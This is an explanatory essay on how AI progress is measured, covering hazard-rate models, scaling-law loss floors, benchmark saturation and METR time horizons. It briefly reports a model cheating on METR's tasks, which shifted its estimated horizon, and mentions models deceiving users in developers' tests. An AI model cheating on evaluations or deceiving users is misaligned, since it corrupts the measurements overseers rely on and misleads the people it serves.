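Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizon, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

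success rate = 2^(−task length / half-life)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the half-life. For 99% success it is 1/69 of the half-life, and for 99.9% it is 1/693.

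Ord's evidence was that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. This curve predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. But the gap seems systematic. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate implies a factor of about three.

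Human results fit the model less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under the model, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the data mixed people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

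In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, which has a number k that lets the hazard rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

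This revision makes a big difference at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the task length at 99% success is about 1/1,160 of the length at 50%, instead of 1/69. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", though many practical uses need at least that much reliability.

Hazard rates may not actually fall, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose that for half of the tasks, success halves with every 10 minutes of length, and for the other half it halves with every 100 minutes. Every task has a constant hazard rate. But the overall success rate is 72% for 10-minute tasks, 56% for 20-minute tasks and 47% for 30-minute tasks. Each extra ten minutes lowers it by a smaller proportion, so the hazard rate seems to fall. This happens because the harder tasks mostly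 fail at longer lengths, and the easier ones make up most of the remaining successes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot separate these two explanations, and used repeated runs of the same tasks instead. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others of equal length, the tasks themselves must differ. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising one. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappears when Zhao counts only tasks that METR timed people doing.

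In his first paper, Ord also took the good fit of a constant hazard rate as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The fit alone can't show this, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors throughout a task also has a constant hazard rate, though a lower one than an agent that repairs none.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have used both kinds of measure for decades. Their bounded measure is the correlation between the forecast and the actual weather, after subtracting what is normal for the place and season. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, count values above 60% as useful and values above 80% as highly accurate. For three-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, the correlation rose from roughly 85% in the early 1980s to about 98%, leaving almost no room to rise further. The European Centre for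 Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) plots its forecast skill on an uneven scale, presumably because gains near the top would otherwise be hard to see.

The corresponding open-ended measure is the lead time at a fixed level of skill, such as the number of days ahead at which the correlation drops to 80%. Bauer and colleagues report that this lead time was growing by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* reports that one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

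One day per decade is steady growth, but it is addition, while the formula for an agent's steps gives multiplication. The difference comes from how errors behave. An agent's errors are separate events, but a small error in a weather forecast's starting conditions keeps growing. For large weather systems it doubles roughly every day or two. If it doubles every d days, then:

lead time = d × log2(largest tolerable error / starting error)

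If a weather forecast's errors double every d days, halving the starting error extends the forecast by d days, however long it already was. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds about 3.3 × d days, or five days if errors double every day and a half. The same cut in an agent's error rate would multiply the length of the tasks it can complete by ten.

Physics limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, even though the measure has no ceiling by definition. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones, so removing finer and finer errors adds less and less time. If the first halving of error added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed four days. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather, and about a month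 for large-scale patterns.

Recently, the open-ended measure, lead time at 80% correlation, suggested a plateau that other measures don't support. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found no clear recent improvement in this lead time, although the average error of six-day forecasts was the lowest yet. They explain that variation within and between years partly hides the trend, and that single forecasts had improved less than ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For ensemble forecasts of temperature over Europe, ECMWF reports that the lead time at a fixed skill level passed ten days for the first time in 2024. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the following year's gain in skill as the largest in over a decade.

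### Checking every step, or none

The value of a gain in step accuracy depends on how the user handles mistakes. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and the user checks every one, at a minute per check and ten minutes per correction. At 90% accuracy, the job takes the user 2,000 minutes, half for checks and half for corrections. At 99%, the total falls to 1,100 minutes, and at 99.9% it falls to 1,010. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the user's time by only about 8%, and going on to 99.99% would cut it by less than 1%.

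Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% lets a user leave it unattended for ten times as many steps. If the user accepts a 50% chance that the whole run succeeds, the run can grow from 69 steps to 693. If the user needs a 99% chance, it can grow only from one step to ten, still too short for most jobs.

The first user could also save much more time by checking only some of the steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the job contains about one error, and checking a random tenth of the steps would take 100 minutes instead of 1,000. But the user would miss that error nine times out of ten, so saving 900 minutes is worth it only if a missed error sets the user back less than about 1,000 minutes (900 divided by 0.9).

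## Which AI measures have a ceiling built in?

Loss, the prediction error that developers reduce when they train a language model, has a floor instead of a ceiling. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The average loss over a large body of text is the model's *cross-entropy*.

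Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The next word after "The capital of France is" is almost certainly "Paris", but thousands of names could follow "My sister's name is". A perfect predictor would give each possible continuation its true probability, and its remaining loss would be the *entropy* of the text.

A fair coin is a simpler example. Someone who gives heads a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693, and no other prediction does better. Someone who gives heads 60% has an average loss of about 0.714. The coin's entropy accounts for 0.693 of that, and the other 0.02 or so is the predictor's own error. The same split holds for any language model, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo explain in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026):

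cross-entropy = entropy of the text + excess error

The excess error is the *reducible loss*. It is zero only if the model gives every possible token exactly its true probability.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how loss falls as models and their training data grow. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

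L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the estimated entropy of the text. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built at DeepMind to test their findings. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

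L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Entropy makes up 87% of that loss, so a better model could remove only the remaining 0.247, the reducible loss. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about 100 times the training compute, L falls to 1.81. Total loss drops by only 6%, but the reducible loss halves to 0.124.

E/L is an efficiency ratio, with the best achievable loss as the numerator because lower loss is better. The ratio was already 87% for Chinchilla, and the larger model would raise it to 93%. Anyone who tracked only this ratio in 2022 would have thought that language models had almost finished improving.

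Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, shows how much a small change in total loss can matter. Gopher used about the same training compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so Chinchilla's total loss is 3% lower and its reducible loss is 19% lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

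### How far away is the floor?

Nobody can measure the entropy of text, E, directly. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve to models of unlimited size with unlimited data, so the estimate depends on the fit.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the same formula. This gave an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its own fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published constants were also rounded too heavily. The unrounded value of β was 0.2849, and using 0.28 instead overstates Chinchilla's data term by about 15%. With the original constants unrounded, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.94.

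With all of the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 and E/L is 92%. The reducible loss is 0.157 instead of 0.247, so moving the floor by 0.13 removes more than a third of the estimated room for improvement. The tenfold increase in parameters and data still cuts the reducible loss by more than half.

The formula may also be wrong. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that it often fits much worse than other methods, including a small neural network trained to predict the loss. They add that it lacks theoretical support. For computer code, the estimated floor depends heavily on which formula is used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a substantial E with the Chinchilla formula but a value near zero with an alternative called Farseer.

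*Scaling Laws for Code* defends the lower value by arguing that a long enough stretch of code appears only once in the data, so only one continuation ever follows it. That argument seems weak, because a long enough series of coin tosses also appears only once, and the next toss is still unpredictable. The floor for code may well be low, since code follows strict rules, but the uniqueness of long passages doesn't show that it is.

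Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor for web pages from August 2026 at 0.317 per byte (roughly one letter), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. This isn't directly comparable with Chinchilla's E, because a token covers several bytes and the texts differ. The low end of the range is 18% below the central estimate, so the floor is still uncertain.

Researchers can find a minimum for the reducible loss without knowing the entropy. If they average the predictions of two separately trained models, the pooled prediction has a lower loss than the two models have on average. The pooled loss can't go below the entropy, so the single models' average reducible loss must be at least as large as the difference. Pooling doesn't reveal errors that the models share, so this minimum is too low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that pooling reveals a growing fraction of the reducible loss as models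 get larger.

The floor also depends on the context the predictor is given. "My sister's name is" becomes easy to finish if an earlier page gives the name. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), more parameters and more data don't lower the floor. It argues that added context can't remove all of the uncertainty either when the right output depends on somebody's subjective preference. It advises firms not to automate that part of the task.

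### From loss to accuracy

A low loss has no obvious practical value, so most people judge a model by how often it gets answers right. Fogelson and colleagues connect the two with a simple model. A test question usually has one right answer, so its answer tokens have very little entropy and nearly all of the loss on them is reducible. If the reducible loss per token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ). For an answer of T tokens, all of which must be right, the probabilities multiply:

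accuracy = e^(−T × ℓ)

For a ten-token answer, Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.247 gives an accuracy of about 8%. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, accuracy rises to 29%. The table extends this calculation to smaller and larger scales, and each row takes about 100 times the compute of the one above.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss | E/L | Reducible loss | Accuracy on a ten-token answer |
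|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.68 | 63% | 0.992 | 0.005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 77% | 0.494 | 0.7% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 87% | 0.247 | 8% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 93% | 0.124 | 29% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 96% | 0.062 | 54% |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 98% | 0.032 | 73% |

Like the formula for an agent's steps, the accuracy formula assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. The table also uses the average reducible loss on ordinary text, although the answers on a particular test may be much easier or harder to predict. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The percentages also depend on the floor, which is uncertain. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the step from 8% to 29% becomes a step from 21% to 50%.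 The formula is therefore useful for showing the shape of the curve, but it can't forecast a score.

How much improvement a whole-answer score shows depends on the length of the answer. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters raises accuracy from 78% to 88% on a one-token answer, but both models score practically zero on a 100-token answer. Scoring whole answers can also make steady progress look sudden. On a ten-token answer, the same step raises accuracy from 8% to 29%, but it reduces the average number of wrong tokens from 2.2 to 1.2, which looks much less dramatic.

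### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shape

Reducible loss roughly halves with every row of the table, but accuracy rises unevenly, by 0.7, 8, 21, 25 and then 19 points. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%.

If the reducible loss falls as a single power of compute, the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of compute is steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or about 37%. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer percentage points than the one before, even though it cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion.

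Scores on real benchmarks don't always start at zero. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%. Most benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, each with its own S-curve, so the curve for the average score is more gradual. Fogelson and colleagues cite two earlier analyses that found S-shaped relationships between scores and the logarithm of compute. One of them covered MMLU and BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks.

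A score can also approach its ceiling without any change in the model. Some developers let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the model will solve about 40% of the problems with ten attempts each and 99% with 100. In practice scores rise more slowly, because the model fails a few hard problems on almost every attempt. This kind of score is useful only where there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as an automatic test of a computer program.

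### Tests with mistakes in them

The highest valid score on a benchmark can be lower than 100%. If an exam has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. An improvement from 80% to 90% on this exam halves the number of answers marked wrong, but it closes two-thirds of the gap to the highest valid score.

Mistakes of this kind have affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI systems try to fix. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that many of the problems models often failed had tests that would reject a working solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had such faults. That is about 82 of the 500, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly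 could score as little as 84%.

A higher score than that is still possible, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and reject others. But near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may reflect memorization rather than ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects equally good alternatives.

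Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions, and test material that had leaked into training data. They did not estimate how far these problems lower each benchmark's ceiling.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 benchmarks from the reports that AI developers publish with new models, and scored each one for saturation. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce:

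index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly separated. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

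The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Normally the standard error would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, which would make almost any gap on a very large test look real. To avoid this, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. The index is 0.96 on a test of 400 questions and 0.82 on a test of 10,000. If all 10,000 questions counted fully, it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, but the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count.

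They also looked at which design choices kept a benchmark useful for longer. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula, but also because a longer test can distinguish between models that a shorter one can't. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Several popular precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of answers. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help either, though only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer. Age had a modest effect in the simple comparison, with 43% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, and the trend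 was not statistically significant.

Some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated, since the index doesn't separate the two, and stagnation can end. It did for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says that a brute-force search program won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%, and that similar programs dominated for the next three years. Making language models larger barely helped. Then systems that adapt or reason while working on a puzzle arrived, and the best competition entry reached 53.5% in 2024. By July 2026, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* page listed that model at 97.5%. The low early scores reflected the methods of the time and didn't show where the puzzles' ceiling was.

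### Shares of human work

Other bounded measures compare AI systems' work with that of people. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests AI systems on tasks that professionals do in their jobs, such as preparing a legal brief. Experts in the same occupation compare the result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties.

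A score of 100% would mean that the experts never preferred the professional's work. A system whose work was equal in quality would score lower, and its score would depend on how often the experts called a tie. With no ties, it would score 50%. If a third of the comparisons were ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, it would score 67%. Mistakes in grading lower the ceiling in the same way as mistakes in an answer key. If graders pick the worse piece of work 5% of the time, a system whose work is always better will average only 95%.

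A win rate also stops measuring improvement once the opponent has no chance of winning. In the standard model of competitive games, which Fogelson and colleagues describe, a player's win rate is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Strength can keep growing, but the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a chess program's win rate against humans no longer shows whether the program is improving.

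The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an AI system's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Because one unacceptable part can make a whole project unacceptable, the rate should follow the same S-shape as accuracy on long answers. If each project has ten essential parts, a system that gets each part right 80% of the time completes 11% of projects, and a system that gets each part right 95% of the time completes 60%.

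An automation rate of 100% would mean that the system could do every project in the collection. Freelancers could still have work, because the collection is a fixed sample of what clients ordered in the past, and clients who can get those projects done cheaply may start to order more ambitious ones.

AI companies also publish the share of their own code that AI systems write, and some estimate the share of their research that AI leads. At the 100% ceiling, people would write none of the code but might still decide what to build and check the result. The meaning of 100% for research depends on what counts as leading and who makes the ratings.

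These shares don't measure the total amount of work. Suppose an AI system writes 80% of a company's 100,000 new lines of code in one month, and 90% of 300,000 lines in a month a year later. The share rises by only ten percentage points, but the AI system's output more than triples, from 80,000 lines to 270,000. The company's programmers also write more, 30,000 lines instead of 20,000.

Some shares would ideally be zero. One is the rate at which a model misbehaves in developers' tests, for example by deceiving its user, which can't fall below 0%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the expected harm is this rate multiplied by the average harm per incident, which could grow as models become more capable. If the rate halved every year while the average harm tripled, the rate would approach 0% but the expected harm would rise by 50% a year.

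### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems on how efficiently they learn unfamiliar games. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and has several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the AI system took compared with a human:

level score = (human's actions / AI system's actions)²

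Because the efficiency ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% instead of 50%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The ARC Prize Foundation stops the attempt at about that point.

The human figure comes from ten members of the public who try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, for example the third of five. It accepts a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so a typical person would probably score well below 100% on the benchmark.

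Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system can earn extra on a level by using fewer actions than the human. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a level can score at most 115%, although the printed formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. The difference has little effect on the total, because a second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes four of the five levels therefore can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is.

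To score 100%, a system would have to finish every level of every game at first sight and use, on balance, no more actions than the human. A system that used half as many actions would get the same score. Removing the caps would raise the ceiling but not eliminate it, because every level has a shortest possible solution.

A lower score can mean that a system failed a level or that it finished every level inefficiently. For example, a system gets 67% on a five-level game if it matches the human on the first four levels and fails the last, or if it finishes all five but takes 22% more actions than the human on each.

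The software around the model also affects the score. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. With the second setup, a later model can raise the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it learns the games in far fewer actions.

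## Which AI measures are open-ended, and how open-ended are they?

METR's time horizon has no defined maximum, but METR calculates it from success rates, which cannot exceed 100%. Most open-ended measures of AI similarly use a formula to convert bounded results to a scale with no upper limit. Those results determine how far up the scale anyone can measure.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

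METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Its original suite combined three benchmarks because no single one was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest benchmark has 66 small software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

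To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits times that differ by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

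An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 50% at zero and approaching 100% for large positive numbers. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so h is the task length at which P is 50%. P is 80% when β(log h − log t) is 1.39, which always happens at a task length shorter than h.

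Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

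Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41 per doubling. On this curve, its chance of success is 81% on a one-hour task, 60% on a six-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Opus 4.5's curve is steeper, so Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.4 times as long at 50% success but only 1.4 times as long at 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task whose length matches its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time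 on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows about 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The estimate since 2023 had been 165 days with the older, smaller task suite. The models were the same, so the difference came from the measurement. The new suite and test software lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper.

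### Running out of long tasks

METR can find where an agent's curve crosses 50% only if its suite includes tasks that the agent usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that when Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

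The shallow curve makes the problem worse, because at β = 0.41 the success rate near the horizon falls by only about ten percentage points each time task length doubles. A ten-point change in how often the agent passes long tasks therefore changes its horizon by a factor of about two. With five such tasks, the result on one changes the pass rate by twenty points. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

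The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite reaches its limit only if one accepts a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. This seems right for 80%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, although its 50% horizon had already reached METR's 16-hour limit. However, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require adding many tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 99%.

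METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, as it did in November. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the January suite as nearly saturated a month after its release. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create suitable tasks fast enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. By then, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The programs were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

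Cost is one reason longer tasks are hard to add. Timing three people on a 170-hour task, about a month's work, would cost around $76,000 at $150 an hour. If horizons double every four months, the cost of timing a task at the new horizon does too. METR already relies on expert estimates for some tasks, and it would probably need more estimates for a suite of month-long tasks.

Other horizon suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests how well models do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. As a result, the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well, and even a rough estimate required adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks.

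### Whose hours?

A horizon of two hours means two hours of work for the people METR timed. METR thinks those times are probably too long, because outside contractors start with less knowledge of a project than employees have. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

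These errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. For example, if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

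In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the sample of people is too small and too close to METR's own circle, and the tasks too artificial, to show much. METR agrees that the tasks are artificial. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. These features shouldn't affect how models rank on the suite, but they make it unsafe to treat the hours as hours of ordinary work.

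OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

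Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Even so, Naam gets a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google, he gets nine minutes. Horizons predicted from the models' benchmark results are 33 and 41 times longer. He infers that progress on real work is much slower than the METR chart implies. That is a fair reading of the 80% figures, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. Perhaps agents are learning to do longer tasks but still fail many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request.

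### Ratings

In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of competitive games, the chance that player A beats player B depends on their strengths, S_A and S_B:

P = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

The odds of a win are S_A/S_B, so a player who doubles in strength doubles its odds against every opponent. An Elo rating R is the logarithm of that strength, stretched so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten:

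P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. With an 800-point lead, the odds are 100 to 1 and the chance is 99%. The rating keeps rising by equal steps while the win rate flattens near 100%.

Jones's Hex programs showed that perfect play puts a ceiling on ratings. In chess, ratings bunch together well before any program plays perfectly, because a draw counts as half a win. If a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. If the program draws 98%, the lead shrinks to 7 points. Most experts believe chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the best programs may already be close to the top of the scale for games from the normal starting position.

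Organisers of computer chess tournaments get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each program play both sides. This produces more wins and spreads the ratings out again. However, the ratings then partly reflect how well programs play positions they would never have reached on their own.

Language models also have ratings on the website Arena, where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If voters chose at random 10% of the time, a model whose answers were always better would win 95% of its votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points. A later model could still rate higher by beating the first one, so random voting limits the gap between two models more than it limits the whole scale. Voters' ability to judge answers is a stricter limit. When they can't tell which of two mathematical proofs is correct, the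 model that wrote the correct one gains no advantage.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index tries to do for benchmarks what a rating does for games. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about 50 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduce those scores.

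This example shows how the index connects a saturated benchmark to a harder one, with α set to 1 for both:

| Model | Capability | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| New | 5 | 99.3% | 73% |

The new model scores near 100% on the first benchmark and the old one scores near zero on the second, so neither benchmark compares the two well. The middle model has an informative score on both. It is three units above the old model and three below the new one, so the index puts the old and new models six units apart. Epoch can extend the scale indefinitely by adding harder benchmarks.

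The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

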